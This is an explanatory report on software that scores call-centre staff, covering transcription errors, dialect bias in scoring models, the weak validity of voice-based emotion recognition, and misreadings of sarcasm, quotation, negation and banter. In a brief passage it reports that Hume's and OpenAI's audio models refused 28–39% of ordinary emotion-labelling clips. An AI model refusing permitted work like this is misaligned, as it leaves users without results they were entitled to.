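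Newer recognisers also write text for audio that contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports tests on noise in which four other systems, including versions of Qwen and ByteDance's Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25–35% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own system. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running. This cut how often it wrote text for audio without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

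Training a model to write nothing during silence can reduce invented text, but it can also make the model miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, against 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or sound was repeated. This could disadvantage people who stammer. Zolkepli got better results by training on both silent clips and clips that really contained the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The retrained model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases. On harder real-world audio without voices, it still wrote words almost half the time.

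An employer that can't retrain a model can first remove silence with a voice activity detector, but this may also remove quiet speech, as in the whispering tests by Mansoor and colleagues. Keeping the audio is therefore safer, because a person can check whether anyone really said a phrase before it counts against the speaker.

### Who adapts to whom?

People who expect a machine to misunderstand them often change how they speak. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of less-represented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast about voice technology. When it failed, 83% said they repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58% said they switched to another way of speaking or modified their speech. In the other three places, where the survey offered more specific answer choices, 71% said they slowed down and 73% said they spoke louder.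 One Gulf Coast participant reported using "my white voice" with Siri, and someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

The survey had no comparison group, and speakers of standard American English also repeat themselves to their phones. The participants had volunteered for a study of this problem, so the percentages may be too high. About half of them said they sometimes gave up on the technology when it failed. An agent whose employer scores every call cannot do that. An agent who slows down so that the software can follow will take longer over each call, and may lose marks for speed even if the software gives more marks for the required phrases.

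Employers or vendors could instead adapt the software to the speaker. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, did this for learners of English in India, Indonesia and Latin America. For each region, they trained a small add-on to an existing model with about 9,000 utterances, chosen because they were likely to contain names. The word error rate fell from 13–21% with the company's previous model to 6–10%, and the share of names and similar terms transcribed correctly rose from 53–55% to 80–85%. Training each add-on took only about six hours on a single graphics processor.

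Much of that gain came from replacing a weak model. A commercial service with no regional training already had a WER of 7–13% in the same test and got 79–81% of names right. Compared with that service, the add-ons lowered WER by one to three points and raised name accuracy by one to four. Husain and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write most of the reference transcripts for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from their model learning to transcribe as Gemini does.

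Training a system on regional speech requires recordings of speakers from the region. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 76% said they would provide voice samples to improve the technology, even though it had often failed them. Staff would be less free to refuse if their employer asked, and they might reasonably want a promise that the samples would not end up in their performance records or train their replacements, as the South Korean agents' corrected transcripts did.

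### When the transcript is perfect

Even a flawless transcript can lead to an unfair score if the scoring software rates one dialect higher than another. Suppose one agent says, "He's not in today, but I'll have him call you at three," and another says, "He not in today, but I'll have him call you at three." The customer learns the same thing from both. Both agents should get the mark for arranging a call back, but the second may not get the mark for sounding professional.

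In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models had learned this bias from labels written by people. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

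In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training with human feedback had made the models more positive about Black people when a question named them, but it did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. A company that tests its scoring model only with direct questions about ethnic groups could therefore miss a bias against a dialect.

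The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. More recent work suggests one reason why the problem might persist. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Deas and colleagues, which found that African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. The filters developers commonly use to discard badly written pages also removed this dialect more often than mainstream American English. A model trained on so little of a dialect could easily learn to treat it as a mistake. But the study by Deas and colleagues didn't measure how current models score an agent's calls.

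Recognition errors may sometimes remove dialect features from the transcript that the model scores. If the recogniser turns "He not in today" into "He's not in today", the agent may get a better mark because of the error. If the company then buys a more accurate recogniser, the agent's score could fall even if the agent speaks the same way as before, and the company could easily mistake this for a decline in the agent's work.

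Following AWS's advice to avoid highly subjective questions would also reduce this risk. A preference about grammar is much less likely to affect the answer to "Did the agent give a time for the call back?" than the answer to "Was the agent professional?" Telling the model which dialect the agent speaks might also help, as it helped Sap's human labellers, but a company would have to check that it works. It could take 50 real transcripts, have someone who speaks the dialect rewrite only the agent's grammar, and score both versions. Any consistent difference in the scores would come from the wording, since nothing else would change.

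## Can software tell how a speaker feels?

Speech emotion recognition works from the sound of the voice, so perfect transcripts would not fix its mistakes. On acted recordings, it can now identify the intended emotion more often than individual listeners do. It does much worse on ordinary conversation, and tone of voice is only weakly related to how people say they feel.

### From sound to label

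Older systems cut a recording into very short slices and measure the pitch, loudness and roughness of each. They then summarise the measurements over the whole clip, for example by calculating the average pitch and how much it varied. A statistical model learns which combinations of these summary values go with which emotion.

Software needs to combine several features of speech because single features are ambiguous. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured mostly acted speech in Chinese, German and English. Angry speech averaged 4.8 semitones higher in pitch than neutral speech and happy speech 4.6, so a raised pitch could mean either. Sad speech hardly differed from neutral speech in pitch. Emotion accounted for only about 8% of the variation in average pitch, while gender and language accounted for most of the rest. A system that ignores a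 person's usual pitch can therefore mistake a naturally high voice for a sign of emotion.

Newer systems start from a large model that has learned general patterns from unlabelled speech and turns each slice of sound into a long list of numbers. In the simplest set-up tested in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier averaged each of 1,024 numbers across the clip and converted the averages into seven scores, one for each emotion. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, but it is hard to explain why a clip was labelled "angry". Speech-capable language models take the recording and a written instruction to pick an emotion from a list, and reply in text.

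Emotions in speech can be labelled with names or on scales. *MATER* (2025) describes a large collection of podcast clips labelled both ways. Each clip has one of eight names, such as anger, contempt or neutral, and scores out of seven on scales from calm to active, weak to strong and negative to positive. A mildly irritated customer can be rated slightly negative and fairly calm on the scales, but someone using the names would have to choose between "angry" and "neutral".

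### Where the correct answers come from

To measure accuracy, researchers need correct labels, and they usually get them from actors or listeners. They may ask an actor to sound angry and label the clip angry, or have several people listen to a clip and vote on the emotion.

Giordano and colleagues used an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips, each labelled with the emotion the actor intended and the votes of five listeners. Individual listeners chose the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common of the five votes matched it for 79.1% of clips. Listeners often confused fear with sadness and joy with surprise, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the clips.

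Suppose five people label the emotion in the heating customer's "Great", said in a flat voice. Two choose anger, two choose sadness and one chooses neutral. Giordano and colleagues broke such ties by taking whichever tied emotion came first in their list, so this customer could be labelled angry simply because anger was listed before sadness. They also tried training on the full split of votes, here 40% anger, 40% sadness and 20% neutral. This did little to change which emotion the model ranked first, but it brought the model's probabilities closer to the listeners' votes.

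Neither kind of label records what the speaker felt. A system that matched every listener's vote would have learned how voices sound to other people. An employer could use it to check whether an agent comes across as rude, but it would not show that the agent was angry.

Researchers often blur this difference. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition. Sixteen gave health care as a purpose. That use requires knowing a patient's real state, yet 11 of the 16 tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech. They also cite an analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work, many of which treated the output as a true record of a person's inner state that could inform hiring and firing.

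### Does a feeling have a sound?

Psychologists disagree about how closely emotions correspond to their outward signs. In a widely cited 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that people express the same emotion differently in different situations, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. The review was about faces, but a similar argument applies to voices. People raise their voices when they are angry, when they are delighted and when the phone line is bad. Wong and colleagues describe critics who question whether outward signs can reveal an inner state at all, partly because psychologists haven't agreed on how to define emotions.

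Researchers who think the voice carries emotion point to experiments with unfamiliar languages. Geng and colleagues cite several in which listeners identified emotions in foreign speech more often than chance. In their own test, six Chinese speakers who had never learned German identified the emotion in 73% of German clips, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is hard to explain unless cultures share some vocal signs of emotion. German listeners identified 92% of the same clips correctly, so culture may also matter.

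Both sides could be right, because an actor is trying to be understood. The experiments with foreign speech show that people can communicate an emotion by voice when they want to, but not that an agent who is hiding boredom sounds bored. To test that, researchers need to ask the speakers what they felt.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 unacted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated how calm or excited and how negative or positive they felt, and outsiders rated the same recordings. On the study's measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The outsiders' ratings of calm or excited did not agree with the speakers' at all (−0.04). A model trained on podcast listeners' ratings agreed fairly well with the outsiders (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers (0.03), so it misjudged the speakers' feelings much as the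 outsiders did. Its agreement with the speakers was higher on negative or positive (0.26), and models that used only the transcript reached about 0.3.

Agreement on whether the speaker felt negative or positive rose to 0.8 for the monologues that mattered most to the speaker and fell to near zero for those that mattered least. The 0.8 came from a language model reading transcripts, and the same model had judged which monologues mattered, so the figure needs confirming. If the pattern holds, call-centre software would be less accurate for agents, whose performance it scores, than for customers, because an agent explaining a tariff for the thirtieth time that day has much less at stake than a customer with no heating in January.

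The largest of these studies on speakers' own feelings is *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, 934 young adults made 12,285 short phone recordings and reported how they felt at the time. Predictions from traditional measures of tone correlated at 0.15 with contentment and 0.11 with arousal (how activated someone feels). For sadness, the tone-only model gave almost the same prediction for everyone. Predictions from the words correlated more strongly, at 0.36 for contentment and 0.32 for arousal.

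These correlations are easier to judge when converted into how often the software would correctly guess which of two randomly chosen recordings had the more contented speaker. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.15 makes the guess right about 55% of the time, and 0.36 makes it right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The study probably understates what tone can reveal. Koch and colleagues asked people to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings, which favours words over tone, and differences between phones may have distorted the sound. Call-centre headsets are more uniform. Even so, an employer would probably learn more from the transcript than from the tone, and European law is less strict about sentiment in text than about emotion inferred from a voice.

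*Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* reports better results for tone. Acoustic features were the most useful for distinguishing positive from negative daily feelings, although nothing reliably tracked how activated the students felt. The associations appeared mainly when the researchers compared a student's voice with the same student's voice at other times. A system that compares an agent's voice with that agent's usual voice might therefore do better than one that compares different people. But the employer would need to keep a voice profile of each agent and probably ask for regular mood reports, which many staff would find more intrusive than the original score.

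### Accuracy on acted and natural speech

Software now does very well on acted speech. The best model that Giordano and colleagues tested identified the actor's intended emotion 82.5% of the time, against 66.4% for individual listeners. Another widely used collection, IEMOCAP, consists of scripted and improvised scenes by ten actors. People identified its four main emotions with 69% accuracy, according to *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022). *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a speech-capable language model, Qwen2-Audio, reached 82% after training on the collection. The people and the model may not have judged exactly the same clips, but software is clearly now at least as accurate as individual listeners on acted speech.

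Emotion is much harder to recognize in natural speech than in acted speech. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2-Audio on 35 collections in 15 languages. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines how many clips of each emotion the model found with how often it was right when it named that emotion, then averages the results so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. The model averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on speech from podcasts, television and other media. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since acted clips are mostly labeled with the emotion the actor was told to express, while the others are labeled by listeners' votes.

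A 2025 competition on podcast clips produced similar scores. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finished in the top three with a macro-F1 of just over 41 on eight emotions. The listeners who labelled the podcasts often disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for IEMOCAP, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

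Such disagreement limits how well any system can do. If three out of five listeners call a clip angry and two call it sad, a system that picks the majority answer still contradicts the other two. In the Italian recordings, a model trained on the most common vote matched it on 92% of clips where all five listeners agreed and 48% of clips where the vote was tied. About 19% of the competition's training clips had no agreed label. The organisers left such clips out of the test, but a call centre can't leave out its ambiguous calls.

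Outsiders have difficulty testing the software on real calls because companies keep the data to themselves. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes this problem with written customer-service chats, and voice recordings are at least as sensitive. Staff who use the software can describe how it behaves, but they can't supply an error rate. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), one call-centre worker said the software that issues alerts about customers' attitudes "merely judges by volume level" and often mistook normal volume for a bad attitude. Most of the staff ignored the labels and said they could easily recognise a customer's emotion themselves.

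A vendor's accuracy figure for real conversations also depends on how the vendor counts. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested free software on conversations between patients, relatives and clinicians. One model had an accuracy of 24.2%, 55.4%, 85.1% or 90.6%, depending on the counting method. The highest figures come from counting by class, which can reward a system for every emotion it correctly rules out. If software with seven options calls a neutral remark sad, it has mislabelled the remark but correctly ruled out the other five options, so it scores five out of seven. A buyer should ask what share of the remarks the software labelled correctly, and how often its "angry" labels were right.

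The results from speech-capable language models can depend on how their instructions are worded. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction for Qwen2-Audio, without special training, its score changed by more than 20 points on 11 of the 35 collections. A supplier could therefore change everyone's scores by editing a sentence that customers never see. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) reports that Hume's voice model refused 39% of the clips and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio refused 28%. The best of the seven models had a correlation of 0.42 with experts' ratings.

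Most of these models are small or more than a year old, and current ones may well match the listeners' votes better. But the listeners would still disagree with each other, and their votes still wouldn't show what the speaker felt.

### New recordings and new languages

A model can lose much of its accuracy on recordings from a different source, even in the same language. *SETEAB* (2026) reports that when models were trained on one collection of English recordings and tested on another, the best model averaged 37.5% accuracy. The same problem can arise when an employer buys a model trained on actors and uses it on staff.

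Larger models sometimes transfer better to new recordings. After training on television dialogue, Qwen2-Audio scored 81.6 on IEMOCAP, almost the same as the 82.4 it reached after training on IEMOCAP itself. Its developers haven't disclosed its original training data, which may have included some of the test clips. On podcasts it scored between 26 and 34 whichever of four collections the researchers trained it on, even though one of them consisted of other podcast clips. This model seems to have had more trouble with natural speech than with unfamiliar recordings.

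Geng and colleagues compared people and models on a change of language, using four emotions.

| | Chinese speech | German speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Model trained on Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| Model trained on German | 52.2% | 98.9% |

Each model beat native listeners in the language it was trained on but did much worse than foreign listeners in the other. More elaborate training raised the two low scores to 70.7% and 58.5%. The two sets of recordings differed in speakers as well as language. All the German clips came from one professional actor, so the 98.9% partly reflects how well the model learned his habits. Each group had only six listeners, too few to safely conclude that Germans judge emotion in Chinese speech better than Chinese listeners do.

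The practical remedy is to train the software on the language the speakers use. When the researchers trained the Chinese model on German emotional speech, it reached 98.5% on German. A multinational company would need labelled recordings, ideally of ordinary conversation, for every language its agents speak.

### Differences between groups

Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested five speech-capable language models on television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. When the models had only the English audio, their accuracy for women and men differed by between 0.5 and 7.9 percentage points. The test had about 500 English clips from women and 460 from men, so a gap of up to about six points could easily be due to chance. Only Mistral's Voxtral had a larger gap. The published gaps don't show whether accuracy was lower for women or for men.

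Ultravox had the smallest gap, but it was wrong about two-thirds of the time for everyone. Adding a transcript raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 38.4% but widened its gap to 7.3 points, while adding one to Voxtral cut that model's gap to 2.5 points. Results also varied by language. With audio alone, Kimi-Audio got 55% of the English clips and 27% of the Japanese ones right, while Voxtral got 39% and 49%. An employer would have to test the product it uses in each language, since neither overall accuracy nor results in English would predict its results in the others.

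A gender gap can arise from the training clips. If most of the happy clips come from women, a model may learn to associate a feminine voice with happiness, and a cheerful man would tend to get a lower happiness score than an equally cheerful woman. In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this problem by making one gender about 20 times as common as the other for each emotion. They then produced more varied examples with voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the emotion. This gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the other methods they compared. Because the skew was artificial, the experiment does not show how large the bias is in products on sale.

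Pang and colleagues compared genders and languages, and Tsai and colleagues compared genders, races and ages, so neither study can confirm British union representatives' suspicion that tone scoring penalises some accents and neurodiverse staff. The suspicion is still reasonable, because some autistic people speak with flatter or more varied intonation than listeners expect, and a model trained on listeners' votes would also learn the listeners' misjudgements. The model could then repeatedly misjudge the same people, as happened with two girls in ProPublica's test.

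### The trained cheerful voice

Service workers learn to sound pleased to hear from people. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this kind of work emotional labour, meaning that employees manage their feelings, or how they display them, as part of the job. A worker using a practised cheerful voice is doing much the same as an actor asked to sound happy, and many of these models learned from recordings of such actors. The software is therefore likely to give the worker a high score for happiness, whatever the worker feels.

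A score based on tone of voice is arguably right for an employer who wants to measure how agents sound to customers. Customers hear only the voice, and an agent who stays pleasant through a bad day has done the job well. The same score would be nearly useless for detecting stress or burnout, because the most skilled agents would hide them best. A manager who relied on it could overlook an exhausted agent who still sounds pleasant and call a contented agent with a flat voice to a wellbeing meeting.

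Training everyone to sound cheerful also makes the scores less informative. If twenty agents have all learned the same bright greeting, more of the remaining difference in their scores will come from natural pitch, microphones and chance, but a ranking would still put one of them last.

A cheerful voice can also be wrong for the call. Someone ringing about a dead parent's estate may find it offensive, and a customer complaining for the third time may think it insincere. Labels such as "happy" don't show whether listeners believed the speaker or thought the tone suited the occasion. Neither does the South Korean check for a voice near the note *sol*, though it isn't presented as a measure of feelings.

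An employer could test what its emotion score measures. For a few hundred calls, it could ask customers how friendly the agent sounded and have an outside researcher collect the agents' confidential ratings of how they felt. If the score correlated with the customers' answers but not the agents', the employer could keep it as a rough measure of friendliness and stop calling it a measure of emotion.

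## How do these systems misread irony, quotation and context?

A person listening to the heating customer say "Great" hears the irony because they know her boiler has just failed for the third time, which they couldn't learn from the word or her tone. Quotation, banter and talk about things that never happened cause similar trouble, because an accurate transcript can still lead to a false accusation.

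### Irony and sarcasm

Research on spoken sarcasm relies heavily on television. MUStARD, a 2019 collection of sitcom clips, was followed by the larger MUStARD++, which has 1,202 clips, half of them sarcastic. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech-capable language model, on some of these clips without training it for the task. On macro-F1, where 100 is perfect and guessing scores about 50, the model scored 53.9 from the transcript, 58.6 from the recording and 61.8 from both, so hearing the speaker helped only a little.

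People recognise irony far better from the sound of speech than from a transcript. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) used statements from German satirical programmes and treated viewers' unanimous labels as correct. Other people then judged the same statements from either the transcript or the audio recording alone.

| German satire, macro-F1 | Transcript only | Recording only |
|---|---|---|
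| People | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| Best model | 87.8 | 66.8 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model that is free to download, did best on the transcripts, so matching people at reading this kind of sarcasm no longer takes an expensive system. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the recordings but trailed people by 21 points. Satirists put the joke into their words, so the transcript results are probably a poor guide to how well a model would catch sarcasm that isn't in the words, such as a customer muttering "Great".

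Models also misread written irony. On *CEI* (2026), a test of implied meaning, the best model got 25.0% right, against 54% for the majority of human annotators. The seven models tested averaged only 15.2% on sarcasm and irony, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Recognising that a line is sarcastic seems to be easier than working out what the speaker meant by it.

Adding the recording to the transcript also creates new mistakes. In Li and colleagues' English test of 181 clips, it helped the model detect 23 sarcastic remarks it had missed but caused 11 new false alarms. On Chinese stand-up comedy, it corrected 34 misses and caused 43 new false alarms. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, found the same pattern in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's false-alarm rate on English clips rose by 13.2 percentage points when it had the sound as well as the words.

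Chen and colleagues traced many of these false alarms to high pitch and irregular pauses, although sarcastic speakers in the English clips had lower voices than sincere ones. To test this, the researchers took sincere clips that two Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses by about half. The models then classified between a third and three-fifths of the English clips as sarcastic, depending on the model and on whether the words were still intelligible. The same changes caused errors less often in Gemini, at most 17% of the time. A customer service agent with a high voice who pauses while an account loads could plausibly trigger the same error.

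Half the clips in these collections are sarcastic, but sarcasm is much rarer on ordinary calls, so most alarms there would probably be false, as with the school microphones. Phone calls may also differ from sitcoms in other ways, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) notes that little labelled material exists for sound-only settings such as phone calls.

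Newer models do make some use of delivery. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, gave Qwen3-Omni English sitcom clips and checked how often it rated a sarcastic clip as more sarcastic than a sincere one. It did so 77.5% of the time with the original sound and 66.9% with the pitch and loudness flattened. When the researchers kept the melody of the speech but garbled the words, the figure fell to 37%, worse than chance. Clip length explained part of that fall, but even after a correction for length, the model did clearly better with flattened speech than with garbled words.

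### When the software detects sarcasm and ignores it

A system can detect sarcasm and still act on the literal words. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice agents from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba recruit volunteers for a food drive. When the caller agreed in a mocking voice, all four agents signed the caller up in all five runs. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded sarcastic, three agents could usually tell the mocking recording from a sincere one, and the fourth mostly got the two the wrong way round. All five human listeners heard the sarcasm. The test used a single script in a synthetic voice, so it shows that agents can fail to act on sarcasm they detect, but not how common this is.

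*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the system should do. Eight scenarios involved sarcasm. On average, four systems acted correctly on a sarcastic call, and 14 never acted correctly on any. In one scenario, a shop customer responds to a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on." Thirteen systems identified the sarcasm when asked about it, but all 13 still started the warranty sign-up.

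These systems answer calls rather than score the staff who do, but monitoring software has the same problem when it fills in a checklist item such as "Did the customer accept the warranty?" If it mistakes sarcasm for acceptance, it could credit the employee with a sale that the customer never wanted. The software may not detect a sarcastic tone at all because, as Mangla points out, speech-recognition vendors such as AssemblyAI and Deepgram compute their sentiment scores from the transcript.

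One possible remedy is to describe the speaker's tone in the transcript. When Mangla added a written description of the caller's voice, a text-only model scored 0.76 out of 1 on the calls where sound mattered, while no audio system scored above 0.57 without help. The descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the voices, so they were always right. On a real call, software would have to write them, and if it mistook high pitch for sarcasm, the error would carry over into the model's score.

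### Reported speech, use and mention

A language model mostly does better than the phrase list that penalised the heating agent for "calm down", because it can read the rest of the sentence. The best measurements come from written text. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it, such as a post explaining why a rumour about vaccines is wrong.

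GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether the reply was itself hateful or misleading, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Explaining the distinction in the instructions reduced the errors.

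Current models probably handle clear cases better than GPT-4 did, but not all software has improved. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open classifiers and Perspective, a widely used moderation service, on tweets. Some of the highest-scoring tweets only quoted or mentioned hate. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, still lists as an open question how well models distinguish mention from use.

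Most of this should apply to speech too, because a model that scores a call works from a transcript. But quotations are harder to detect in speech, because writers sometimes use quotation marks, while speakers use a pause or a change of voice, which transcripts usually omit. Agents at work do tend to introduce quotations with phrases such as "you wrote" or "he told you", though, and a model can use these if the speech recogniser transcribes them.

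### An agent reads a complaint back

Suppose a customer sends the heating company a message through its website: "Your engineer is a lying idiot and you're all thieves." An agent rings to confirm the complaint and says in an even voice, "You wrote, 'Your engineer is a lying idiot and you're all thieves.' Have I got that right?" The customer says yes, and the agent logs it. The agent has followed procedure, but the software could produce the following results.

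| Stage | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The right words, without quotation marks |
| Speaker labels | Correct, because the agent has a separate channel |
| Phrase list | Alerts for "idiot" and "thieves", both against the agent |
| Sentiment from the transcript | A strongly negative turn for the agent |
| Emotion from the voice | Neutral |
| Checklist scoring | Depends on the question |

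The manager writing the form may not notice the difference between "Did the agent insult the customer?" and "Did the agent use offensive language?" The first is a fair question, and a good language model would probably answer No. The second is riskier because the literal answer is arguably Yes.

A small recognition error could make it much harder to tell that an agent is quoting a customer. Suppose the agent reads back a customer's message by saying, "You wrote, 'you're all thieves.' Have I got that right?" People say "you wrote" quickly, and if the recogniser drops it, the transcript will show the agent telling the customer, "you're all thieves." Direct quotation keeps the original pronouns, so "you", which meant the company in the customer's message, now appears to mean the customer. The only clue left is the question "Have I got that right?" A supervisor who sees just the flagged sentence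 won't have that either, though twenty seconds of the recording would settle the matter.

An agent's job also affects how many false flags they get. Someone who reads back five abusive messages a day reads 100 in a month of 20 working days. If GPT-4's 8.9% error rate applied to those messages, the agent would get about nine false flags a month, while a colleague in sales who never reads a complaint aloud would get none. The rate comes from written replies to hate speech, so the true number could be quite different. But any ranking by number of flags would partly measure who handles complaints.

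### Negation and hypotheticals

Language models rarely make the phrase list's crude mistake with "not very happy", but they still make other mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated the same answer in 37–71% of cases after a question was negated. For instance, a model might still answer Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models were nearly perfect on positive prompts and all were significantly worse on negated ones, even though negation changed their internal processing.

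These negation tests are short written puzzles, and they don't show that a model would mistake "I'm not happy" for praise. They are more worrying for questions on a manager's form, such as "Did the agent avoid blaming the customer?" or "Did the agent not interrupt?" According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy can differ dramatically depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix, like the "un" in "unlikely", or as the word "not". The paper also cites a study by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. A manager can avoid the problem by asking "Did the agent blame the customer?" and counting No as a pass.

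Like quotations, hypotheticals are easy to misread because the speaker says the words without asserting them. An agent might tell a customer, "If I'd hung up on you, you'd have every right to complain." A teacher running a safety lesson might ask what pupils would do if somebody brought in a gun. A phrase list would match "hung up on you" and "gun" regardless of the "if". A language model can take the "if" into account, but the figures for negation don't measure how reliably it does so.

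### Banter and swearing

Software tends to treat strong language as hostile whoever it is aimed at. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 38% of the tweets that the classifiers scored as most hateful were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group. Workplace monitoring could similarly misread a worker who drops a pan and swears at it, or two cooks who have worked together for years and greet each other with words that would get them sacked if a customer heard.

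Slurs that a group has reclaimed are harder still, because the same word can be affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. This adds to the dialect bias found in other tests of offensive-language software. The models were mostly small or old, and included GPT-4o.

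Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Gligorić and colleagues got better results when they explained the distinction between use and mention. I think the results differ because of where the evidence is found, but neither study tests that directly.

Words such as "he said" usually mark a quotation, but a post may contain nothing that shows whether the writer belongs to the group.

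A recording of colleagues holds more clues to a speaker's meaning than an online post, including laughter and the other person's reply, but software may not use them well. *Safe Guard* (2024) describes a prototype for detecting hate speech in live virtual-reality voice chat. A GPT model working from the words was 95% accurate but raised too many false alarms. Adding audio features reduced the false alarms but lowered accuracy to 75%. Laughter during speech was one source of error.

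An employer could supply the missing facts by entering each worker's ethnicity or sexuality into the software, but few people would want their employer to keep such a file to judge their jokes. Banter can also be less friendly than it sounds. The target may laugh along because objecting would make things worse, and the transcript would look the same as if they had enjoyed the joke, so somebody has to ask them privately.

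### Words credited to the wrong speaker

*SEAL* (Kumar, Paturi and colleagues, 2025) explains that speaker labels go wrong most often when the speaker changes or two people talk at once. Both happen often in arguments. Short replies are also hard to label because they contain so little evidence of who is speaking. In an example from *Do We Still Need Audio?* (2025), one person asks what time it is, and the other repeats "What time is it?" before answering. Software that used only the text attributed the repeated question to the person who had first asked it. The same mistake could happen when an agent repeats a customer's words to check them.

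Software can also split one person into two speakers after the acoustics change, as happened in a clinic recording described in *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025). When software labels a long recording piece by piece, an early mistake can spread to later turns, according to *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (2025).

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) estimates that the software gets 10–20% of conversational speech wrong. At 15%, a disciplinary meeting with 20 minutes of talk would include three minutes that the software missed, invented or attributed to the wrong person.

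Language models can correct some of these errors, because the words often reveal who is speaking. "You've charged me twice" almost certainly comes from the customer, but "Oh, for God's sake" could come from either side, so the model's answer is a guess. Kumar and colleagues combined a language model with information from the audio and cut errors in identifying the speaker by 24–43% on collections of telephone speech.

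The people in the conversation could correct the labels. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows short summaries during a meeting and accepts brief corrections. It reduced wrong-speaker errors by 53% on a standard set of meeting recordings, with a language model simulating the users. This works only if participants see the transcript while they still remember who said what. An agent who first sees it at a performance review three months later probably can't correct it.

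### Background that the recording lacks

Some context, such as the details of the heating customer's earlier breakdowns, is in the company's records but not in the recording. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what makes a remark toxic, not just evidence of whether it is. If so, software that labels isolated sentences isn't measuring harm, however accurate it becomes.

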